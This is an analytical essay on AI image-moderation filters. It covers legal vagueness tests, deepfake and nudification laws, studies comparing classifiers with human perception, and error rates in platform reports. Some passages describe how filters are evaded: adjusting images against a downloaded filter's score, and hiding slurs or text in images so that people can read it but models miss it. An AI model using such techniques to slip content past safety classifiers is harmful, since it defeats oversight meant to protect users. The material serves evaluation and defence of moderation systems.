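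Congress responded with the law in *Williams*, which replaced a test based on what viewers think with one based on what the person offering a picture believes or wants others to believe. Dissenting in that case, Justice Souter objected that people could now go to prison for offering images that were themselves legal.

"Appears to be" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an image looks like a person, as even a cartoon does, or that viewers would take it for a photograph of one. The doctors testing Parkinson's patients had to guard against the same ambiguity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids it with its test of whether a reasonable person could tell the forgery from an authentic picture.

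An experimenter could test whether people can tell the forgery from real photographs by mixing them together and asking which is which. If people do no better than chance, they can't tell. The statute doesn't specify how much better than chance they would have to do, or whether they may zoom in. But this gap matters less than it would in a law that relied on appearance alone. For an adult's picture, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the person is identifiable and did not consent to publication, and that the defendant published it knowingly.

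The European Union's definition of a deep fake is looser, because it mentions only "a person". Read literally, it is met if one gullible viewer is fooled, which repeats *Hicklin*'s reliance on the susceptible reader. If each viewer independently has a 1% chance of mistaking a crude fake for a real photograph, the chance that it fools at least one of 500 viewers is over 99%. Regulators can avoid this by reading "a person" as a typical person. The consequences are also milder than under the American laws, since the EU requires people who deploy AI to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. A company that is unsure can label the image and publish it anyway.

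### Challenges to deepfake laws in 2026

Recent American challenges have mostly relied on objections other than vagueness. Montana requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against a political action committee and a former legislator (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet, says the court was concerned about viewpoint discrimination because the law singled out criticism.

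A Minnesota law against election deepfakes has fared better so far. It covers people who know, or reasonably should know, that they are spreading a deepfake within 90 days before an election and without the consent of the person shown. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court declined to block the law while the challenge continues, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports.

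Minnesota's newer law on "nudification" tools is the more important one for companies that run generators. It bars them from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part the original photo did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes the liability as strict, meaning the state need not prove fault.

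Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued in July 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists its legal theories as overbreadth and restriction of speech by content, and does not mention vagueness. Leaving vagueness out is sensible, because people will usually agree on whether an image shows a body part that the original did not, although they may disagree about "realistic". The company argues that the law forbids too much. According to MPR News (2026), its examples include satirical pictures of President Trump in scant clothing and of Musk himself.

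Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) agrees that the law is overbroad and contrasts it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld the earlier law in 2020 because the legislature had written it narrowly and included exemptions. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that xAI has effectively conceded that many applications of the new law are constitutional and has not shown that the unconstitutional ones outweigh them.

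No court has settled this argument. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law but did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement during xAI's appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote in early November.

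The fine is so large that a company might block many legal images to avoid it. Suppose an image is worth ten cents to the company and the state always collects the full $500,000 for an illegal one. Releasing an image then loses money on average whenever the chance that it is illegal exceeds one in five million. No filter can distinguish probabilities that small, so the company would do better to block whole kinds of image. Prosecutors would surely not pursue every illegal image, but a company can't count on that. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. This is weak evidence of overcaution, because the change may have removed only images that the law forbids.

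### Whether a filter cures vagueness

In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about officials who inspected films before anyone could show them. *Burstyn v. Wilson* held that New York could not refuse a film a licence because a censor considered it "sacrilegious". A week later, in *Gelling v. Texas*, the Court cited *Winters* in reversing the conviction of an exhibitor in a town whose censors could ban a film if they were "of the opinion" that it had the wrong sort of character.

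If the Texas town had replaced its board with a classifier and a fixed threshold, and then left the program alone, each film would have received the same verdict whoever submitted it. The censors' moods and friendships would no longer have mattered. This would have reduced arbitrary enforcement, the second ground of vagueness.

But the town would now be enforcing a different rule, "scores above 0.5 on this classifier," which is a formal property as definite as anything in *Williams*. An exhibitor still couldn't read the rule in advance, just as he couldn't read the censors' minds. Knowing the written policy would help only to the extent that the classifier follows it. In Google's test of its sexual-content policy, a user who understood the policy perfectly would still have mispredicted the filter about 9% of the time. The operator can also change the rule overnight by moving the threshold,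 without changing the written policy.

Consistency also doesn't settle who should make the policy. In *Grayned*, the Court objected to laws that leave basic decisions to police officers and juries. A filter leaves the same decisions to whoever labels the training images and sets the threshold. But those people decide once for everybody, and an outsider can examine one threshold more easily than the decisions of a thousand officers.

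Operators can reply that published policies and worked examples give users the notice that the rule itself lacks. American law offers some support. The Court in *Grayned* was uneasy about the words "tends to disturb" until it saw how Illinois judges had interpreted similar words in a Chicago ordinance. In *Winters* it treated the state court's narrowing as if the legislature had written it into the statute. A company that publishes its policy with several hundred example images and its decision on each might give users more guidance than many criminal statutes do.

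However, the examples have to be numerous and varied. The majority in *Winters* thought that "so massed as to incite to crime" could acquire a meaning only through concrete instances, and added that "This one example is not enough." The examples should also show what the filter did, including its mistakes. If the company publishes only the answers it wanted the filter to give, users learn the policy but still have to guess how the filter will apply it.

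Giving people the filter itself would go further. Google lets developers download ShieldGemma 2, so they can score a picture before deciding what to do with it. Frankfurter warned in his *Winters* dissent that very specific laws create "too easy opportunities" to defeat their purpose, and a downloadable filter has the same drawback. Somebody with a private copy can keep adjusting a forbidden picture until its score drops below the threshold, so an operator has a legitimate reason to keep its filter secret.

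How much notice users need depends on what happens to them when a filter blocks their picture. In *Winters*, where a bookdealer faced a criminal conviction, the Court demanded more certainty from criminal laws than from civil ones. A blocked user usually loses only the picture and a few seconds, and can try again with a different request. Sparse notice seems tolerable in that case, but it is much harder to defend if the operator also closes accounts or reports people to the police based on the same score.

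## Do filters see what people see?

A filter can enforce a rule about what viewers see only if its classifications match what they see. Researchers have compared the two on ambiguous pictures, such as a power socket that resembles a face or a landscape whose shapes spell out a word. Such pictures are probably rare in a generator's ordinary output, but they are a useful test because a program can't identify the face or word by recognising the rest of the scene.

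### Faces in objects

For *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 photographs from the web in which people see a face in an object or a texture, and removed any with a real human or animal face. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading program for finding human faces, on this collection, called Faces in Things. The two versions scored 7.9% and 2.8% in average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect detector.

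That behaviour is right for a program meant to find people, since a camera shouldn't focus on a coffee stain, but wrong for a filter that enforces a rule about what an image appears to show.

Training the detectors on part of the collection raised their scores to 33.9% and 27.1%, still far from agreement with the annotations. Training them on animal faces instead gave 16.7% and 15.4%. According to the paper, animal faces closed about half of the gap between detectors trained on human faces and detectors trained on illusory ones. Its figures support that for one version of RetinaFace, but for the other the reduction was less than a third.

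Hamilton and colleagues also worked out which random images should look most like faces. In one of their two models, a face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. If each kind turns up λ times per region on average, the probability of getting exactly one right feature is λ × e^(−λ), and the probability of getting no wrong ones is e^(−3λ). Multiplying these together over four regions gives

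*P* = λ⁴ × e^(−16λ).

The probability of a face is highest when λ is 1/4, or an average of one feature of any kind per region. Smoother images have too few features to make a face, and busier ones have too many in the wrong places. In tests on noise with different amounts of detail, both people and the retrained detectors reported the most faces at an intermediate level. An operator could therefore predict which textures will cause trouble, although the experiment doesn't show that people and detectors found faces in the same images.

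### Six models and a plain square of colour

Vision-language models can err in the other direction. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cropped the face-like region from each of 4,536 of these photographs and gave it to six models, which had to classify it as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Annotators had seen 3,408 of the faces as non-human.

RetinaFace accepted about 1% of all the regions as faces. Three of the six models, however, labelled 45% to 56% of the non-human faces "human", though people had seen those faces as dogs, cartoon characters or monsters. In the question, "human" meant "a human face", so this answer doesn't mean that the model mistook a socket for a person.

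To find out whether the models were responding to the faces at all, the researchers took 400 of the non-human regions and made three controls for each. One was a piece of background from the same photograph. Another was the region itself, cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and the last was a plain square of the region's average colour. They asked the same question each time. This is how often, in per cent, each model answered "human":

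| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51 | 52 | 59 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19 | 28 | 86 | 31 |
| CLIP, larger version | 44 | 51 | 87 | 87 |
| ViT | 5 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face. If "human" counts as a hit for a face-like region and a false alarm for a background, the sensitivity formula from the experiments on people gives a *d′* of about 1.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and zero for Qwen2-VL.

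Qwen2-VL called every plain square human. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of the squares in a few words, it described a person every time, usually standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when they sent the question with no image, so its answers about blank squares came from what it had learned about typical questions and pictures rather than from the squares.

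CLIP compares an image with a short text for each category and picks the closest match. The smaller version labeled 86% of shuffled tiles as human, but only 71% of photographs of real faces. Though CLIP is old, this result still matters because several open-source moderation filters are built on it.

The human labels in this comparison may largely reflect how one viewer read the faces, since Hamilton and colleagues thank one person, Karen Hamilton, for "hundreds of hours of annotations". The annotators could also choose "robot", which wasn't among the models' five options. Neither point explains why Qwen2-VL reported a person in a square of plain beige, where nobody would see one.

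All six models are small. The three that answer in words have roughly two to seven billion parameters, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop. We can't assume that a leading model would describe a person in a blank square. SmolVLM never did, though it is about the same size as Qwen2-VL.

### How the question changes the answer

Chen and colleagues also kept the images fixed and changed the wording of the question. One version gave only the five category names. The version used above described each category as a kind of face, except for "other", which was "none of the above". Another version added the sentence "This crop may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. The table again gives the percentage of "human" answers.

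| | Names only | Kinds of face | Hint added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, face-like regions | 11 | 59 | 96 |
| LLaVA-1.5, plain colour | 12 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL, face-like regions | 9 | 51 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL, plain colour | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A wider definition of "human" can explain why the models called more face-like regions human, but it can't explain their answers about the blank squares. For LLaVA-1.5, *d′* measured against backgrounds was −0.3 with names only, 1.4 with the descriptions and −0.8 with the hint. A negative value means the model called backgrounds human more often than faces. When people looked for faces in Müller and Hartmann's experiment, expectations changed only their criterion, but rewording the question changed whether the face affected LLaVA-1.5's answer at all.

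For CLIP, the description of "other" mattered most. When it was "none of the above", the smaller version put only 0.5% of shuffled images in that category, because the phrase doesn't match any picture. The same model put 62% of shuffled images and 98% of plain squares in "other" when each category had four texts and those for "other" included phrases such as "household objects without a face". A moderation filter that works this way needs good descriptions of harmless images as well as forbidden ones.

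A written policy is also a description of categories, so rewording it may change which features of an image the filter responds to. Small models may be unusually sensitive to wording, but it has large effects on recent models too. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 well-known illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The study collected 460,800 answers about these images from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

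When asked which line was "actually" longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and Haiku at most 13%. When asked which line "looks" longer, the models again gave the illusory answer, and did so 71% to 89% of the time even when the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. When one line really was 10% longer, they usually picked it, so they could detect real differences in length.

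Anyone who writes a filter's prompt has to choose between asking what is in an image and asking what the image looks like, as the doctors testing Parkinson's patients did. The same model could easily give different answers to "Does this image show a real person?" and "Would this image look like a photograph of a real person?" Only the second question matches a rule about what an image "appears to show", so an operator who asks the first out of habit will be enforcing a different rule.

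Even when asked how an image looks, a model may not base its answer on the image. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion for people, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. They had apparently recognised a famous figure and given the usual answer for it. Watanabe relied on earlier research for what people see rather than testing them, but that research is solid for illusions this old.

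### Messages that people can read

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on content that people can see. The researchers assembled 1,571 generated images that look like ordinary scenes but contain a hidden slur or hate symbol. Three of the researchers checked each image. They could make out the message straight away in 1,031 images, and in the other 540 only in special circumstances, such as when they viewed a blurred or smaller version or had a hint.

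Six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial, then judged the images. The best, an open-source program called Q16, flagged 20.9% of the images with slurs and 24.5% of those with symbols. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 1%. Nine vision-language models did worse than Q16, with a best result of 10.2%, even though some prompts warned them to look for hidden patterns.

Some of these programs clearly failed because they could not perceive the hidden messages. GPT-4o could interpret the slurs and symbols, since it flagged every one that the researchers displayed openly, but it flagged only about 3% of the hidden ones. OpenAI's classifier flagged fewer than 5% of even the openly displayed messages, so its score on the hidden ones is little evidence of what it can perceive.

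Blurring each image and then stretching its contrast raised GPT-4o's score from 3% to 70%, by removing the fine detail of the scene and leaving the large shapes.

Qu and colleagues call these scores "accuracy", but they are recall, because every image in this test was hateful. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The scores don't show how many harmless pictures GPT-4o would flag after the same blurring.

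The researchers did include harmless images when they trained their own detector. Half of its test images contained hidden hateful messages, and half contained hidden digits or everyday objects. Its precision was 0.931 and its recall 0.947, which imply that it flagged about 7% of the harmless images. This was a demanding test because the harmless images also had something hidden in them, but it doesn't show how the detector would treat images with nothing hidden.

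Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, looked more closely at false positives on the same collection. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of harmless images it releases, so flagging everything scores only 50%. Simple rules that used one kind of blurring or contrast adjustment reached about 60% at best, because they caught more hateful images but also flagged more harmless ones. Their own detector compares the original image and six altered versions of it with a library of known slurs and symbols, and learns which versions to rely on. It caught 95.9% of the hateful images and released 90.6% of the harmless ones, a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It can't be expected to find a slur that isn't in its library, and Chen and Soydaner report that it did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

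### Which viewers could read them

The three people who checked the images for Qu and colleagues knew the list of 62 possible messages. That is a strong hint, so ordinary users might notice fewer messages. A filter that releases an image hardly anyone can decipher may or may not break a viewer-defined rule, depending on the conditions the rule specifies. Many of the 540 harder images would be permitted if the rule counts only people who see them at full size without a hint, but they might be forbidden if it also counts people who scroll past a thumbnail, since shrinking an image can make the message easier to see.

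In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 114 people posts in which a word hidden in the picture turned an innocent-looking caption into a harmful message. The viewers had no warning about the hidden words. When parts of the scene formed the word, phone users judged the post harmful in 71% of their answers and desktop users in 64%. If a post were forbidden when at least 70% of answers judged it harmful, these posts would be forbidden on phones and permitted on desktops. The difference could be chance, because there were only two posts of this type and 17 people on desktops. Four other people, who were told to look for hidden words, found 96% of them.

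Twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, read at most 2.1% of hidden words of the same type. They did much better when objects such as seashells plainly spelled out the word, with GPT-4o reading 91%. So the models have trouble specifically with text that appears only when a viewer takes in the picture as a whole.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The best test of recent ones is *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* by Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), which uses 1,076 images from a working moderation system, mostly profile pictures. The images contain web addresses, contact details and slogans that people can read by squinting. The researchers asked models to transcribe all the text and scored how close each answer came to the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. They also tested the models on shrunken copies in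 place of the originals.

| | Original | One eighth of the size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Specially trained model | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

The gap is still wide for models as companies supply them. Shrinking the image helped two of the four a good deal but made Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra worse at the smallest size, so it isn't a general fix. These scores probably exaggerate how often models miss hidden text in general, because Peng and colleagues built the collection from cases that had caused trouble for a moderation system. Nearly all the images also mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

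The specially trained model has only nine billion parameters, but training raised its score from 26.5 to 88.6, which shows that the gap isn't permanent. During training, a second copy of the model received a shrunken version of each image together with the correct text, and the first copy learned to match its predictions from the original image alone. The training data consisted of 3,489 synthetic images and 2,416 examples of reading text and answering questions about images. The test collection was built separately from the synthetic images, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the final score. But the model scored only 44.6 on another collection of hidden text, and it became slightly worse at reading ordinary documents.

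The experiments also indicate that the model's internal representation of an image loses much of the information about which character is hidden, but retains whether hidden text is present. Before the special training, Peng and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to these representations. It could tell images with hidden text from matching images without any almost perfectly, with a ROC AUC of at least 0.956. For identifying the hidden character, the score was 0.718 or below, where guessing would give 0.5. An operator might use the signal that hidden text is present to send suspicious images to a human reviewer, though Peng and colleagues measured it only on synthetic pairs.

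The evidence on moving text is similar but much more anecdotal. In July 2026 a designer released Ghost Font, which draws letters with drifting dots that people can read only while the dots move. Mixfont's *Ghost Font* page reports that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a decoy message but missed the real one until someone told them exactly which technique to look for. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* (2026) says a reporter got the same result with ChatGPT and Gemini. A related static font seems much less effective. Dugnutt (2026), in *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI*, mentions casual tests in which AI could read it. These were not controlled experiments, but they suggest that some failures happen because the model doesn't look for the right thing, which a better prompt could fix once someone has discovered how the text is hidden.

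### Missing what is there and reporting what isn't

Recent models also report things as present when people can see they are absent. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited pictures of objects to remove an essential part and asked models whether the part was visible. GPT-5.2 answered "clearly visible" or "hard to see" for 42% of the edited pictures, the same rate as the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 25%. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports a similar problem with illusions. Models were almost always right about genuine illusions, but did well below chance when researchers altered the picture so that the illusion no longer held. The paper's explanation is that the web has many genuine illusions with captions but almost no altered ones, so models describe anything that resembles a famous illusion as if it were the original.

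Both kinds of mistake may occur because the model describes what pictures of that kind usually show instead of what the given picture shows. It describes a village when the picture also contains a hidden slur, and it reports four legs on a dog that is missing one. If this explanation is right, filters should do best on ordinary images and worst on those made to look ordinary, which somebody trying to get past a filter would choose.

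Operators usually balance misses against false alarms by moving the filter's threshold, but that works only if forbidden images tend to score higher than permitted ones. Making Qwen2-VL more likely to answer "human" would flag additional backgrounds and blank squares as fast as additional faces. Blurring every image before checking it can reveal hidden messages, but a filter may then block many harmless pictures, as Chen and Soydaner's simple rules show.

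An operator can measure both mistakes by testing the filter on matched pairs of images, one with the forbidden content and one without it. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders recommend using such controls, including a blank image, and reporting the wording of the question with the results. Viewers would still need to confirm that the content is visible in one image and absent from the other, under the conditions in which users will see them. Otherwise, the operator could count the filter as wrong for missing a message that almost nobody can read, or as right for reporting a face that only the annotator saw.

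## How often do moderation filters err?

Most images that reach a filter contain nothing hidden, and filters make mistakes about those too. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 study from the Greek research centre CERTH, compared three moderation tools with human raters on the same generated images.

### Three tools and 1,500 images

The CERTH researchers took captions from news photographs and had a language model rewrite them as prompts for five kinds of harmful image. They gave the original captions and the rewritten prompts to five freely downloadable image generators. They chose 1,500 of the images for people to judge, 250 from the original captions and 250 from each of the five kinds of harmful prompt.

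At least four of the eight raters judged each image, rating it safe, mild, moderate or extreme in each of five categories. In the main analysis, anything above "safe" counts as forbidden. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They then ran the images through OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma 2, with the threshold at 0.5.

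The table gives each tool's precision and recall in per cent, followed by its AUC, the ranking measure used above for toxic comments. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Unlike precision and recall, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

| | Raters' kappa | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 98.2 / 30.4 / 0.92 | 64.7 / 70.7 / 0.83 | 10.0 / 20.1 / 0.50 |
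| Violence | 0.85 | 93.4 / 68.6 / 0.94 | 93.7 / 63.4 / 0.81 | 59.3 / 37.2 / 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 93.3 / 14.9 / 0.95 | 17.5 / 64.9 / 0.71 | 9.4 / 58.5 / 0.68 |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 5.2 / 8.2 / 0.47 | 0 / 0 / 0.49 | 9.9 / 31.7 / 0.46 |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 3.5 / 4.3 / 0.49 | 100 / 6.8 / 0.53 | 22.4 / 56.0 / 0.64 |

The tools did worst in the two categories on which the raters agreed least, but *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* can't show that filters fail where people disagree. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma 2 have no category for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers used the highest score the tool gave an image in any category. A gory picture with no stereotype in it would get a high "stereotype" score, which may be why all three AUCs for stereotypes are slightly below 0.5. The results show that these tools are no use for detecting stereotypes, but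 give little indication of how well a tool built for the purpose would do.

The raters may also have agreed more than a more varied panel would have, especially about hate and stereotypes, because all eight had a Greek cultural background. Even they disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags, because the flags don't show whether the people at the rally want anyone excluded.

ShieldGemma 2 did no better than guessing on sexual content here, although Google's own test found a recall of 90%. Google's policy covers explicit sexual acts, while the CERTH raters also counted suggestive clothing, so one would expect the tool to miss some milder images. But it also failed to rank the explicit images above the rest, with an AUC of 0.51 even when the researchers counted only moderate and extreme images as forbidden. They may have run the tool in a way that didn't suit it, and the result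 deserves little weight until somebody repeats it.

### A threshold that is too high

OpenAI's service caught only 14.9% of the self-harm images, although its AUC of 0.95 shows that it could recognise self-harm. The published percentages imply that it flagged 14 of 94 self-harm images, along with one image that showed no self-harm. It usually gave the other 80 higher scores than it gave permitted images, but those scores were below 0.5, so a filter with that threshold would have released them.

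An operator could fix much of this by lowering the threshold, but that would also produce more false flags. If the scores follow the bell curves that psychologists use to model people's yes-or-no judgments, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.3. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the self-harm images would then flag about 7% of the others, or about 75 correct flags and 97 false ones in this collection. The estimate is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves. An operator might accept this ratio if a flag only sends the image to a human reviewer, but probably not if it closes the user's account.

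No threshold would rescue the stereotype results, because none of the tools ranked stereotyped images above the rest.

Rekognition is probably harder to adjust than OpenAI's service. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.83 for Rekognition on sexual content, the same as a tool with its error rates would have if it gave only yes-or-no results. Rekognition therefore seems to have given the images it didn't flag little or no useful score, so lowering the threshold would do little or nothing to separate the sexual images among them from the rest.

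### Clear cases and mild ones

Some of these errors are failures by anyone's standard, and others depend on where the rule draws its line. The raters' instructions help to separate them. An image is "mild" if its connection to the category "requires interpretation", as with a pose that some people would consider suggestive. The researchers scored the tools twice, once with mild images as forbidden and once with them as permitted. For sexual content, the two sets of percentages work back to roughly these counts:

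| | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or extreme images released (of 124) | 69 | 23 |
| Mild images released (of 60) | 59 | 31 |
| Mild images blocked (of 60) | 1 | 29 |
| Safe images blocked (of 1,316) | 1 | 71 |

The first and last rows show errors under either version of the rule. However "suggestive" is defined, OpenAI's service wrongly released 69 images that the panel considered clearly sexual, more than half of the 124.

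The middle rows are different because the errors there depend on whether mild images are forbidden. If they are, Rekognition makes 125 errors, including the 31 mild images it released. If they are permitted, it makes 123, including the 29 it blocked. The totals are almost the same, but an operator who hasn't decided whether the rule covers mild images can't say which of those 60 decisions were mistakes.

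Whoever writes a filter's rules has to decide whether to forbid mild images, which are much more common in some categories than in others. They make up about a sixth of the images the study counts as violent and more than half of those it counts as hateful. A mild rating doesn't necessarily mean the raters disagreed, since they may all have considered the image mild.

### When forbidden images are rare

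About 12% of the collection was sexual, because the researchers had set out to produce harmful images. Rekognition flagged 201 images for sexual content and was right about 130 of them, a precision of 64.7%. The other 71 were among the collection's 1,316 permitted images, so its false-positive rate, the share of permitted images flagged, was 5.4%.

If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

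precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If one image in 1,000 were forbidden, Rekognition would catch about 707 of the 1,000 forbidden images in a million and block about 53,900 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Its precision would fall to 1.3%, meaning it would block about 76 permitted images for each forbidden one it caught.

OpenAI's service does better because it flags so few images. It wrongly flagged one of 1,316 permitted images, a rate of 0.076%. In the same million images, it would catch 304 forbidden ones and block about 760 permitted ones, so its precision would be about 29%, down from 98.2%.

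That figure depends on a single false positive among 1,316 permitted images. With no false positives the calculation would have given 100%, and with two it would have given 17%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate allows for a precision anywhere from about 7% to 94%. Measuring such a low rate with any confidence requires a far larger test, because at 0.076% a filter would make only about a hundred mistakes in 130,000 permitted images.

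The permitted images were also harder to classify than ordinary ones, since most came from prompts that asked for something nasty. The researchers also ran the service on a larger set of images. Of those made from plain news captions, it flagged 0.2% from one generator and 0.0% from each of the other four, an average of about 0.04%. With that rate in place of 0.076%, precision would be about 43%, or higher if some of the flags were correct.

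One in 1,000 is a realistic order of magnitude for the base rate of forbidden content on a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure excludes what Meta's filters had already removed, so the share among new uploads must be higher. An image generator may have a very different base rate, depending on what its users ask for.

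### What the platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms publish, in the European Commission's summary, "the accuracy and rate of error of their automated content moderation systems". Since July 2025, they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of them:

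| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all decisions that are correct, so when forbidden content is rare, a filter can have high accuracy while missing most of it. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy on users' content while catching 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true if about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, in which case a program that allowed everything would also have been about 98.9% accurate.

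The recall figures probably don't all measure the same thing. TikTok's is 0.938, and Social Media Today reports TikTok's statement that its automated systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review. If both numbers have the same source, TikTok's "recall" is the share of detected violations that were handled automatically, and violations that nobody found don't lower it. A platform with poor detection and few human moderators could therefore report a high recall.

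Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the EU's Digital Services Act never defines "accuracy". A platform may therefore check a random sample of its removals, or it may report the share of its decisions that weren't overturned on appeal. Under the second method, a platform can report higher accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a better use for appeals, which is to calculate a minimum error rate. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong by the platform's own standard. This minimum holds even though people who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts are removed, because errors that nobody appealed can only add to the total. If some reversals were goodwill gestures, the minimum falls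 in proportion. The records are large enough to use. According to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users of all platforms contested about 165 million decisions over two years and won about 30% of the time. This doesn't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong, since people are presumably more likely to contest a bad decision.

Meta also estimates its own precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram across all enforcement at the end of the first half of 2026. (The 96% for Facebook in the table is for automated removals under the DSA, so the two needn't match.) Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content for breaking its policies, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. Meta's false-positive rate is therefore more than fifty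 times lower than Rekognition's on the CERTH images, as it must be for a filter to be usable at such low base rates. Facebook's recall of 52% suggests that keeping the rate this low means missing many violations.

All these figures measure agreement with a company's own policy, as its own reviewers apply it. Between two quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labelled the samples. If so, changes in labelling raised the measured rate by about half. By contrast, a bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives late that year caused extra errors that were malfunctions regardless of what anyone thinks of the policy.

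OpenAI reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts to its image generator ended in an unsafe image. This rate covers only misses, and a filter could bring it to zero by blocking everything, so evaluating the filter also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless requests.

### A breast-cancer poster

One of the best-documented cases of over-blocking occurred in October 2020, when an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for a women's-health campaign. It contained eight photographs of breast-cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, and a nudity classifier removed it. The user appealed, and the case reached the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Facebook's and Instagram's moderation decisions. Facebook then restored the post and agreed that removing it had been a mistake.

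The classifier correctly detected nudity in the picture, but Facebook's written policy allowed nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* says the automated system failed to recognise those words, which were on the image in Portuguese. The system needed to use the text as well as the photographs, because a threshold high enough to release this post would also have released other pictures with the same amount of nudity and no medical purpose. Current vision-language models can read a printed headline in Portuguese, so this mistake should be rarer now.

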